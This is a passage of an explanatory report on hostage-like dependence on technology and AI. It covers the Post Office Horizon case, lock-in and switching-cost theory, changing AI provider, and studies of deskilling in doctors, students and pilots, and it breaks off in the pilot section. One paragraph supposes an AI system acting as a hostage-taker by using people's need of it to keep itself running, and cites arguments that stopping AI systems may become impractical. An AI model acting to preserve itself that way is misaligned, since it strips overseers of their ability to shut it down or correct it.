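# Hostage-like dependence on AI systems

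## What makes dependence on a technology hostage-like?

Dependence on a technology is hostage-like when people rely on a system so heavily that leaving it seems worse than staying, even when the system, or whoever controls it, seriously harms them or threatens to. The phrase is not an established technical term. Sociologists and political scientists study this kind of dependence as part of their work on power. Economists speak of lock-in when past adoption makes switching unattractive, some psychologists write of "nonvoluntary dependence", and AI safety researchers use terms such as enfeeblement and entanglement. It can arise with any technology, but AI systems have drawn attention to it because they can take over whole areas of work, including decisions, that people may later find hard to take back.

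The British Post Office's dependence on Horizon, an ordinary accounting system from the Japanese-owned company Fujitsu, shows the pattern. Its branches have used Horizon since 1999. Faults in the software made money look missing from branch accounts and led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who run the branches, according to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*. By the end of the 2018/19 group litigation, in which sub-postmasters proved that Horizon errors caused the shortfalls, the Post Office knew it was time to replace the system. Six years later, the branches still ran on Horizon and it still produced discrepancies, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*. In November 2025 the Post Office bought another year of Horizon for £41 million, while telling the BBC that it wanted to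 stop using the system as soon as possible.

The Post Office had good reason to distrust its Horizon system but kept paying for it. Its procurement notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), gives the reasons. Horizon combines five systems (financial services, banking, government services, mails and retail), runs on outdated versions of its programming languages and is hard to change because of its structure. No similar product on the market would meet all of the Post Office's needs without significant development. A sudden switch would disrupt service, cause problems with moving data, risk the loss of know-how and leave the Post Office paying for two systems at once.

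### Dependence as need, and as the cost of leaving

Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) gives a sociological definition of dependence that closely fits this case. A's dependence on B rises with A's "motivational investment" in the goals that B mediates, or roughly how much A wants what comes through B. It falls as A becomes able to reach those goals outside the relationship. Emerson specified only the direction of the two effects and left their joint form to empirical work. He also insisted on counting the drawbacks of the alternatives. An employee with other job offers depends less on the present employer, provided that taking one of them does not mean, say, a long daily commute.

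Emerson defined B's power over A as the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, and set it equal to A's dependence on B (Pba = Dab). B has this power even if B never uses it, and it shows only when B asks for something A would rather refuse. Emerson's A and B are people or groups. When B is a machine, the part of the theory about need and availability still applies, but the equation applies more naturally to the company behind the machine, because the company can make demands.

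In Emerson's account, a weaker party can reduce its dependence by placing less value on what the stronger party provides or by finding other sources. The stronger party can also come to value the relationship more, or lose its own alternatives, as an employer does when workers organize. Emerson distinguished these four changes from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its own values so that giving in hurts less. One of his examples is "identification with the aggressor". An office that stops minding its software's mistakes has similarly become more comfortable but is just as dependent.

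Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, argued that dependence is the opportunity cost of ending a relationship, meaning the value of everything a party would forgo, and that this one idea covers both of Emerson's variables. People lose more by going without something they badly want, and less if they can get it elsewhere. Cornering the market in brussels sprouts would give a trader little hold over anyone, because few people would much mind going without them. To show the effect of alternatives, Baldwin suggested asking people whether they would feel dependent on any one of ten drugstores within walking distance, and then on the only drugstore within fifty miles.

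Two of his recommendations are useful for technology. One is to say who depends on whom for what, since a party can be helpless in one respect and free in another. The other is to describe alternatives by how costly they are instead of whether they exist. A government that claims to have no alternative to importing oil has several, but cannot or will not pay for them.

Applied to a technology, Baldwin's idea becomes exit cost, which is everything a user loses by giving up a system, including losses during the switch to something else. A fallback is another way of doing the same work that is ready to use if the system goes away, and having one directly lowers the exit cost. Readiness is the hard part of the definition to meet. For example, the Post Office knew of rival products in November 2025 but still had no fallback.

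### Three conditions and four cases

Dependence is a matter of degree in both accounts, and deep dependence is often harmless. It becomes hostage-like when the system meets a vital need, no acceptable fallback exists, and continued use exposes the dependent party to serious harm or to another party's will. The first two conditions come almost directly from Emerson. The third is added here because, without it, the definition would also cover people who rely on a good product and are satisfied with it.

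People stay with a system as long as they expect staying to harm them less than leaving would. A satisfied customer expects almost no harm from staying, so the comparison hardly comes up. In a hostage-like case, staying does a lot of harm, but leaving would do even more. People act on their own estimate of the harm of leaving, which can be wrong.

Psychologists have some evidence that people stay in harmful relationships because they have poor alternatives and have already invested a lot. *Remaining in an Abusive Relationship* (Rusbult and Martz, 1995) analysed intake interviews at a shelter for battered women and found that women felt more committed to the relationship when they had poorer economic alternatives and had invested more in it, for instance through marriage. A replication, *Using the Investment Model to Understand Battered Women's Commitment to Abusive Relationships* (Rhatigan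 and Axsom, 2006), found that satisfaction, alternatives and investments each contributed separately to commitment. These findings are associations with reported commitment, and a violent partner can deliberately close off a woman's alternatives, which an accounting system cannot do. The studies therefore support only a broad comparison with dependence on technology.

Dependence on electricity is close to total but mostly not hostage-like. A city's need for it is vital, and for most purposes the fallback is a generator or a battery that lasts hours or days. Still, the main harm a grid can do to its users is to fail, and a regulated utility is poorly placed to make demands on the homes it supplies. The dependence becomes hostage-like if someone gains the ability to cut the supply at will, as when a country draws much of its power from a hostile neighbour.

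Whether dependence on insulin is hostage-like turns on Baldwin's question of who depends on whom for what. A person with type 1 diabetes cannot live long without insulin and has no everyday substitute, so dependence on the drug is about as strong as dependence gets. But the drug makes no demands, and in the right dose it does only good. Dependence on a particular maker is separate and varies with how many makers the patient can buy from, as with the drugstores. The dependence of a patient who can buy from only one seller, at whatever price that seller sets, meets all three conditions.

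Dependence on a sole software supplier can also meet these conditions, as it did with Horizon. The branches could not trade without the system, no replacement was ready, and it had a record of serious harm.

A chatbot companion is the hardest of the four cases to classify. Its users are clearly exposed, because the provider, the company that runs the system, can change or withdraw the companion overnight. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also describes how emotional trust could make users easier to manipulate or to mine for personal data. Need and fallback vary from user to user. Someone with friends and family would be hurt by losing the companion but could manage without it. The same source warns that people may withdraw from human relationships in favour of artificial ones, and someone who has done so may need months to find other company. Most such attachments probably fail the test of vital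 need. A few may pass it, though both kinds could feel much the same to the user.

### Overreliance, habit and coercion

*The AI Risk Spectrum* uses "overreliance" to mean trusting AI systems beyond their capabilities. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents, places emotional and material dependence in a category called "overreliance and unsafe use" and the loss of human agency in a separate one. Grouping misplaced trust with dependence is reasonable for a catalogue, but it hides the fact that they need different remedies. Overreliance rests on a false belief, which accurate information about the system's error rate can correct. Dependence can persist despite such information, as it did at the Post Office, which had it from a court case. Overreliance can still lead to dependence, because people who trust a system too much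 have little reason to keep a fallback.

Habit differs from hostage-like dependence because a habitual user would lose little by stopping, and continues only because stopping would take some thought. Baldwin made a related point by contrasting a drunk with an alcoholic. Alcohol affects both, but giving it up is a hardship only for the alcoholic.

Coercion requires a coercer, but dependence does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes coercion partly as a technique that agents use to get other agents to do or not do something, and Kiener's *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Baldwin observed that dependence implies little or nothing about the intentions of the stronger party, who may even be unhappy with the arrangement.

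Hostage-like dependence can therefore exist without a hostage-taker. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sketches how this could happen across a whole economy. People hand over more work to AI through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions that each save time or money, until halting the systems would cut off their livelihoods, much as nobody can now switch off a power grid without immense harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access needed to stop a system, yet find stopping harder and harder because it has no workable alternative. Both texts reason about what could happen, without measuring how far it already has.

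Philosophers disagree about whether such a state is less objectionable when no one is the hostage-taker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of domination describes the neo-republican view that only agents can dominate. On this view, a society deeply dependent on machines would not be dominated until someone took advantage of its position.

If anyone acts as the hostage-taker, it is most likely the provider, because users often need its cooperation to leave. In an earlier extension of the Horizon contract, for example, the Post Office had to arrange for access to Fujitsu's intellectual property and for Fujitsu's help with the handover. A state can also be the hostage-taker, and it may not have to make a demand. In Baldwin's example, Japan depends on Saudi Arabia for oil and adjusts its position on the Arab-Israeli dispute before anyone asks. An AI system could be the hostage-taker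 only if it acted to keep itself running and used people's need of it to do so. Dependence does not make a system do this, but if a system does, dependence makes stopping it more disruptive.

### Alternatives that are gone and alternatives that only look gone

"We have no alternative" can mean different things. The alternative may be gone, so that no realistic amount of effort or money would bring it back, for instance because the people who knew how to do the work have died and left no record. It may still exist but be neglected, like a backup procedure that nobody has rehearsed for years. It may take too long to restore in the time available, even though people know how to do it and have the money. Or it may go unnoticed, because nobody has looked for it or because people rule it out based on an old assumption.

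The AI literature tends to focus on the permanent loss of alternatives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* raises the possibility of a future in which society has dismantled so much of what it needs to function without AI that reversal is practically impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats this outcome as avoidable, since independent fallback systems, tested procedures for switching to them and retained expertise make an interruption less damaging.

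The Post Office turned out to have an alternative to Horizon, but a slow one. When it wrote in 2025 that it could not change contractor, it meant that it could not do so by 31 March 2026. It also had an incentive to put the difficulty strongly, because the rule under which it extended the contract required that kind of reason. By May 2026 it was ready to sign contracts worth about £500 million. Under these, the consultancy Accenture would take over running Horizon, and One View Commerce, an American retail software company, would supply new software for the branches. The Post Office's technology chief expected Horizon to be gone entirely by 2030, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu finally thrown out of Post Office in £500m Horizon replacement deals*.

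Neglect also played a part in the system's survival, which the government blamed on past under-investment. The Post Office may also have overlooked an alternative. It insisted on bespoke software throughout the Horizon years and turned to standard retail products only after abandoning an in-house replacement. OneView Commerce (2026) claims that its product will work without customisation, which seems to conflict with the previous year's statement that nothing on the market would fit without a good deal of it. The company is describing its own product, which covers the point of sale and not the whole of Horizon, so the two statements can both be true. Still, a standard product for the counters might have been worth serious consideration much earlier.

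When a deadline is short, an alternative that takes a long time to adopt can seem unavailable. The Post Office's Horizon contract was due to end in 2023. The Post Office extended it in 2021 and again later, at a total cost of £95.6 million up to April 2025, according to the BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon*. An attempt to move to a new cloud provider failed during this period. Each time the contract was about to expire, too little time was left to switch, so another extension was the sensible choice. As a result, the Post Office spent most of a decade using a system it wanted to leave.

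### Where the comparison with a hostage fails

Unlike hostages, people who depend on a technology have usually chosen it and usually benefit from it. This is a serious objection to calling their dependence hostage-like, because what people gain from a technology is partly the same as what they would lose by giving it up. Baldwin quotes the economist Albert Hirschman as saying that a country's total gain from trade is just another expression for the impoverishment it would suffer if the trade stopped. By that reasoning, a large loss from giving up a technology may show only that the technology is very good.

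The objection is strongest where leaving a technology is hard mainly because people would lose its benefits. But leaving can also involve moving data, retraining staff and running two systems side by side. The difficulty of this changeover can keep people on a bad system even when a better one would give them every benefit they now have. It was largely what kept the Post Office on Horizon, so the comparison with a hostage is fairer there than it is for electricity.

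Dependence can also run both ways. Baldwin retells a story by the writer Norman Angell about two men in a leaky boat, one rowing and one bailing. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he works harder, and the bailer replies that the rower would then drown too. Similarly, a provider that depends on one large customer for its income would be harmed by losing that customer. *Computer Weekly* reports that Horizon is believed to have been Fujitsu's most lucrative contract in Britain.

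The argument from choice also works only if the people who chose the system are the people it harms. The Post Office signed the contract for Horizon, but sub-postmasters had to use their own money to cover losses that the system reported and that had never happened. About 10,000 of them, in addition to those wrongly convicted, are eligible to claim compensation.

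## How do the alternatives to a technology disappear?

The alternatives to a technology can disappear without anyone deciding to get rid of them. People adopt what suits them best at the time and suppliers follow their customers, until the other options are worse, more expensive or gone. Economists developed much of the theory by studying typewriters, railways and video recorders. Most of it applies to AI, though some of it applies better to choosing an AI provider than to choosing whether to use AI at all.

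### Arthur's model of increasing returns

The best-known account is a model by the economist Brian Arthur. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how chance events can lock an economy in to a technology that is not necessarily the best one. In the model, people who need to replace old equipment choose between two technologies, A and B. They arrive one at a time in random order and keep what they choose. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because its makers learn from experience. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

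Suppose that supporters of technology A would value it at 50 units and technology B at 40 if nobody used either, that B's supporters have the opposite values, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 unit to its value. When 30 people have chosen A and 41 have chosen B, A is worth 80 units to one of its supporters and B is worth 81, so that person chooses B. So does everyone who comes later, because B's supporters wanted it anyway and each adoption adds to its lead. In general, A's supporters start choosing B once its lead in adopters exceeds their preference for A divided by the value each earlier adopter adds, which here is 10 divided by 1.

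Before that point, B's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, as if by the toss of a coin. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, points from which the process never returns. In the example, the barriers are a lead of 11 for either side. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, and it takes 121 adopters on average to reach a barrier. If B gets 5 ahead, its chance of winning rises to about 73%. Strong preferences help a technology but do not guarantee that it wins. If B's supporters preferred it by only 5 units, A would win about two times in three.

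The outcome also becomes harder to change. A government would have to offer A's supporters more than 40 units to bring them back to A when B is ahead by 50 adopters, and more than 90 when B is ahead by 100. None of this happens when returns diminish, as with hydroelectric power, where the best dam sites are used first. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) showed, in an earlier version of the model, that people then turn to whichever technology has fallen behind, and the two share the market.

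In the basic model, the two groups disagree about which technology is better, so neither outcome is plainly a mistake. Arthur also gave an example in which everyone ends up worse off. Technology A is worth 10 units to its first adopters and technology B only 4, but B improves faster. After 30 adoptions, either would be worth 13, and after 90, A would be worth 19 and B would be worth 31. The first adopter chooses A because it is worth more at the time, and the second has even more reason to choose it. Each adopter makes the best choice available at that moment, and B never gets started.

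### How often does lock-in do harm?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, replied that harmful lock-in of this kind should be rare. They accepted that early choices have lasting effects, which economists call path dependence, but distinguished three degrees of it. In the first degree, an early choice persists but does no harm, like always parting one's hair on the left. In the second, people choose sensibly given what they know, and later learn that another choice would have been better. In the third, people end up with a worse option even though a better one was known and feasible. They argued that only the third degree is a market failure.

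Liebowitz and Margolis expect few third-degree cases because someone could make money by preventing them. In Arthur's second example, an owner of B who knew how it would improve could pay the first adopters to take it and recover the money from later ones. The payoffs for 100 adopters total 1,750 units for B and 1,450 for A, so B's owner could afford to outbid A's. (Liebowitz and Margolis give a total of 2,090 for B, but the payoffs add up to less.) Arthur's result therefore holds only if adopters cannot see ahead and nobody owns and promotes the technologies.

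The history of video recorders supports their argument. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years before the electronics company RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in 1977. VHS tapes could record for longer, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. By 1983 Betamax's world share was down to 12%, so its large early lead had not been enough to lock buyers in. But Puffert's *Path Dependence* cites research showing that manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so, which is the kind of feedback Arthur described.

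The QWERTY keyboard is a weaker example of harm than its fame suggests. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that typists, typing schools and employers had settled on it early and then could not switch independently, although the later Dvorak layout was much faster. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the experiments behind the claim about Dvorak's speed were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Puffert reports another expert's estimate of about 10%, but accepts that retraining would cost more than it gained.

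Two parts of Arthur's case survive these criticisms. The first is that people often lack foresight, especially about a new technology, and no owner will subsidise an option whose future value nobody knows. The second is that coordinating a switch can be too difficult even when people know of a better option. Britain's railways, for example, used small, outdated coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Puffert cites research by Scott which found that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and many others owned the old wagons, and regulation required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The old wagons disappeared only after the government had nationalised both the railways and the mines.

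Even this may not count as a third-degree case, because nobody has shown that the reform would have been worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis hold that staying is efficient if changing would cost more than it gains. That may be a reasonable test of whether a government should intervene, but passing it does not show that people are free to leave. People in hostage-like dependence stay because leaving would cost them more than staying, so the worst cases could pass the test easily.

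### Switching costs and the hold-up problem

The adopters in Arthur's model never reconsider their choice, so the model explains how options disappear for newcomers but does little to explain why existing users stay. Switching costs, the part of the exit cost that comes from the change itself, explain more of that. A user can face high switching costs even if nobody else uses the product, whereas increasing returns can tie people to a product they would easily give up if everyone else did too.

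Farrell and Klemperer's *Co-ordination and Lock-in* explains that switching costs also give sellers power over customers who have already bought, and that sellers compete for this power in advance with introductory offers and price wars. These early discounts may therefore make up for much of what buyers later overpay, and Farrell and Klemperer think this early competition can adequately replace ordinary competition. It works less well when the person who accepts the cheap offer is not the one who pays later. For example, a manager who saves money with a new system this year may have moved on by the time the price goes up.

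The hold-up problem arises when a buyer makes an investment that is worth much less with any other supplier. *The holdup game* (2020) traces the modern use of the term to the economist Victor Goldberg, who in 1976 described a firm choosing where to build its plants. The firm can pick among several suppliers before it builds, but afterwards its chosen supplier faces less competition and can demand better terms.

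Suppose an insurer builds its claims department around one company's AI model and saves £500,000 a year. It would save only £300,000 with a rival's model, because it has not adapted the department to that model. The provider can now raise its price by almost £200,000 a year before switching would save the insurer more, even if the two models are equally good. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) called this kind of sum an "appropriable specialized quasi rent", roughly what an investment earns in its present use beyond what it would earn in the next best one. They saw two ways to protect it: bringing the supplier into the same firm, or settling the terms by contract before investing.

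Buyers can anticipate this, which limits the damage but causes other losses. An insurer that expects to be held up may invest too little in the new system, and economists usually count this underinvestment as the main harm. It may also pay to keep a second supplier. The theory is better established than the frequency of actual hold-ups. In the standard example, Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies, exploited General Motors after GM had committed to buying from it, but historians have challenged that account.

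### Systems that grow around the first one

People often keep a technology because their other equipment works only with it. Most of the world's railways have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because the engineer George Stephenson had used that width on a coal tramway near Newcastle. None of his original equipment is still in use, but new wheels have to fit the existing track and new track has to fit the existing wheels, so each replacement keeps the old width. Puffert reports that many engineers would choose a broader gauge today but do not think the gain would justify the cost of conversion. Spain, which uses a different gauge from France, put off changing because it would cost an estimated $5 billion.

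The historian Thomas Hughes extended this idea from equipment to people and organisations. In his essay *Technological Momentum* (1994), he argued that society has more influence over a young technological system than over a mature one. As a system grows, it acquires special-purpose machines, large structures, trained staff and a bureaucracy with an interest in its future. It then comes to shape society more than society shapes it, which Hughes called technological momentum. He thought a system with momentum could still be redirected, but that doing so would take more force.

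One of Hughes's cases was the German chemical company BASF, which built large high-pressure plants during the First World War to make nitrogen compounds for explosives. When the war ended, its engineers looked for other uses for the plants and their skills, and turned to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. The petrol cost too much to compete with imported oil, and Hughes argued that the commitment to it helped draw IG Farben, the group that BASF had joined, towards the Nazi government, which guaranteed a market for the petrol. Unlike in Arthur's mechanism, the pressure came from inside the organisation, which wanted work for the plants and engineers it already had.

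A firm that adopts an AI system may also buy complements to it, such as software that connects to it, hire people to run it and reorganise its records so that the system can read them. Each investment makes sense given the earlier ones. After a few years, replacing the system could mean changing much of what the firm built around it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people usually can't tell which technologies will do harm early enough to avoid them. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, other things have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the most serious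 problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

Liebowitz and Margolis would put most such cases in their second degree, where people chose sensibly but were unlucky. For Collingridge, that is the problem, because telling people to choose more carefully helps little if sensible people regularly commit themselves before they can know the harms. He doubted that better forecasting would solve this, and recommended favouring technologies that people can correct or abandon cheaply when they turn out badly. In this report's terms, that means considering the exit cost before anyone has a reason to leave.

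The Post Office's experience with Horizon fits the dilemma fairly well, since sub-postmasters proved the system's faults in court about twenty years after branches began using it. Leaded petrol fits less well. Public health experts warned against it in the 1920s, when it was new, and companies sold it anyway. Governments later banned it despite decades of use, although the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. The dilemma describes a common difficulty but does not always hold, because people can ignore a harm they have been told about and can also undo a deeply established technology.

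With AI, the period when it is easy to change course may be short. A company can start using a chatbot through a web page on the day it decides to, without building a plant or laying track. The harms of relying on it, such as losing people who could do the work without it, may take years to show.

### Competitive pressure to adopt AI

In Arthur's model, people adopt a technology because other adopters have made it more valuable, but they may also adopt it because other adopters have made it worse to stay out. Farmers can control pests with chemicals or with predatory insects that eat the pests. Puffert describes research by Cowan and Gunby, who found that pesticide drifting over from neighbouring fields often makes it impossible to use the insects. A farmer surrounded by sprayed fields then has to spray as well, regardless of which method is better. The insects would work if the whole district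 used them, but someone would have to persuade all the neighbours.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a similar pressure among firms. Those that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind competitors that do. As AI speeds up business, firms need more of it to keep up, and they move from letting it write emails to letting it run projects, departments and supply chains. People who try to check its decisions cannot keep pace. The paper predicts that firms will eventually replace human managers for fear of immediate economic disadvantage, even though no one meant to give up authority. It makes the same argument about armed forces, which could not abandon AI while their rivals kept it.

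Suppose one insurer starts using AI to give customers a quote within seconds. Customers get used to this, and insurers that take two days begin to lose business, so they adopt AI too. People then request many more quotes because asking is so easy. After a year, there are far more requests than the old staff could have handled. Any of these insurers could at first have gone back to manual quotes at some cost, but now none can do so alone, even though none has gained much advantage over its rivals.

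The first steps of this argument are more convincing than the last. Speed matters a lot in some markets and little in others, and customers may prefer a slower firm if the fast ones make expensive mistakes. A firm gains nothing by handing decisions to AI unless the decisions are good enough. A rule that applies to every competitor, such as a requirement for human review, also removes much of the penalty for being careful. States have no authority above them to impose such a rule, so the argument is probably stronger for armed forces than for insurers.

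Adopting AI does not by itself remove the older method, which disappears later and less noticeably. Suppose a company uses AI to translate its documents and at first keeps its translators to check the results. It does not replace translators who leave, and those who stay may lose practice. It also stops sending work to outside agencies. If other companies do the same, agencies close and fewer students train as translators. A company that later wants human translation again will find fewer people offering it, probably at a higher price. Increasing returns then work in reverse, because each customer who leaves makes the older service a little harder to sustain for the rest.

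This kind of loss is usually slow to repair, but not permanent. Higher pay would draw people back into translation, and new translators could train in a few years. But a company that needs a replacement within a month can't wait that long.

### How hard is it to change AI provider?

A company that cannot do without AI may still be able to choose whose AI it uses. Switching is hard mostly because staff tune their work to one model. They write instructions that work well with it, test them, and build checks around its typical mistakes. The same instructions may work less reliably with another model, so staff have to redo much of the testing. The problem is worse for AI agents, which carry out many steps in a row, because a small difference in one step can spoil the ones after it.

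The survey evidence is limited. In 2025, Menlo Ventures, an American venture capital firm, reported that only 11% of the teams it surveyed had changed provider in the previous twelve months. Another 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing. These figures do not show whether teams stayed because moving was hard or because they were happy with what they had.

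Menlo Ventures also estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in late 2023 to 25% in mid-2025. Market shares can change this quickly even if few customers leave, because new projects can go to a different provider while old ones stay put. This roughly matches the theory of switching costs, which predicts that providers compete fiercely for new business and less for customers who are already committed. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, which came first in its estimates, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

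Many companies use several models at once. Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm with investments in AI companies, surveyed 100 technology executives in 2025 and found that 37% were using five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. It also reported that switching was getting harder as companies built more work around agents. Having several models offers less protection if each does a different job, because a model used for writing code is a fallback for the one that answers customers only if someone has tested it on customers' questions.

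Changing AI providers is easier than replacing Horizon was, for several reasons. Many providers accept requests in much the same format, so changing the technical connection may take little work. Competing models can often do the same tasks about equally well, which reduces what a provider can demand before its customers leave. In the insurer's case above, if a rival model saved £480,000 a year, the current provider could raise its price by only £20,000.

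Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The developer cannot take back a copy that a customer has downloaded, and the customer can keep using the same version for as long as it likes, which protects the work that went into tuning. But the customer needs computers and staff to run the model, or another company to run it, and the model may be less capable than the best closed ones.

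Liebowitz and Margolis's argument applies quite well to the choice between AI providers, because each model has an owner with a reason to win customers from the others, and a provider with a better product can offer to pay for the switch. It applies much less well to the choice between AI and the people who used to do the work. Nobody owns human translation as a whole, for example, so nobody can sell it at a loss for five years in the hope of earning the money back later. Open-weight models and similar interfaces across providers don't help with this and may make it worse, because a company that knows it can always change provider has less reason to keep its translators.

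## Do people lose the skills they would need to do without AI?

A company that keeps its translators after adopting AI has a fallback only if they can still translate well. People who let a tool do a task for them may get worse at doing it themselves, which researchers call deskilling. The main studies are of doctors, school students and airline pilots. They give some reason for concern, but the losses they report are partial, and newer studies of doctors have not found the loss that an earlier study reported.

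### Doctors working without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. The clinics used it only on certain dates, so doctors who used it regularly also had days without it. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

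Before the AI software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points had a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it.

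The clinics also became busier at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work could have lowered detection. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so it cannot show whether they were rushing.

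The results with the software switched on are also hard to interpret. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it, although chance could explain the difference. A general change at the clinics, such as the heavier workload, would have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another reading, that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it.

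The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the two clinics where they started highest, which may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

It is not clear that the doctors missed anything dangerous. They found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, although these are too rare for the study to rule out a modest change. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may shift their attention when software takes over part of a task. They might spend less effort on spotting every growth and more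 on inspecting the whole bowel. Budzyń and two of his colleagues replied that the study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed trials to find out whether the effect was real.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before.

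The trial could have missed a small loss of skill. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from about 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so normal improvement could have hidden some loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial didn't count growths under 5 millimetres, whereas the Polish study counted them if they were adenomas.

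Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so the loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also have relied little on the software, since they found no more with it than without it. If the loss is temporary, it matters more in a sudden failure, when people are still used to having AI, than in a planned withdrawal that gives them time to readjust.

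A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at one centre for three years and included more than 4,700 matched cases. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), reports that detection without AI did not decline and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. Some of the software's developers were on the study team. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors in the same study found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI, and suggested that AI draws attention to trivial growths. That would be a problem with using the software, and is only weak evidence on whether doctors can do without it.

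The evidence from medicine therefore still comes mostly from the Polish study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling. Even if AI caused the whole six-point fall, the doctors could still do colonoscopies without AI, though less well.

### Students practising with GPT-4

The evidence from education comes from a randomised experiment, which makes cause and effect easier to establish. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*) gave some students at a Turkish high school access to OpenAI's GPT-4 model while they practised mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in autumn 2023 and involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes. The students had four 90-minute sessions, covering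 about 15% of the term's curriculum.

One group of students used an ordinary chatbot, another used a tutoring version that drew on teachers' input to give hints without revealing the answers, and a third had only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on a test taken without it, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

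The tutoring version shows that AI need not damage learning, but it had no clear benefit on the test, despite the large gain in practice. In both groups, performance with the tool was a poor guide to performance without it. A school or employer therefore can't tell from good results with AI whether it could manage without AI.

These students learned less of a new skill rather than losing one they already had, and the experiment covered only a few hours of teaching at one school. It is better evidence of how skilled people who train with AI will become than of what happens to people who are already trained.

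### Pilots and the autopilot

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner, Jonathan Schooler and colleagues reported on tests of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Without automation, most of the pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display.

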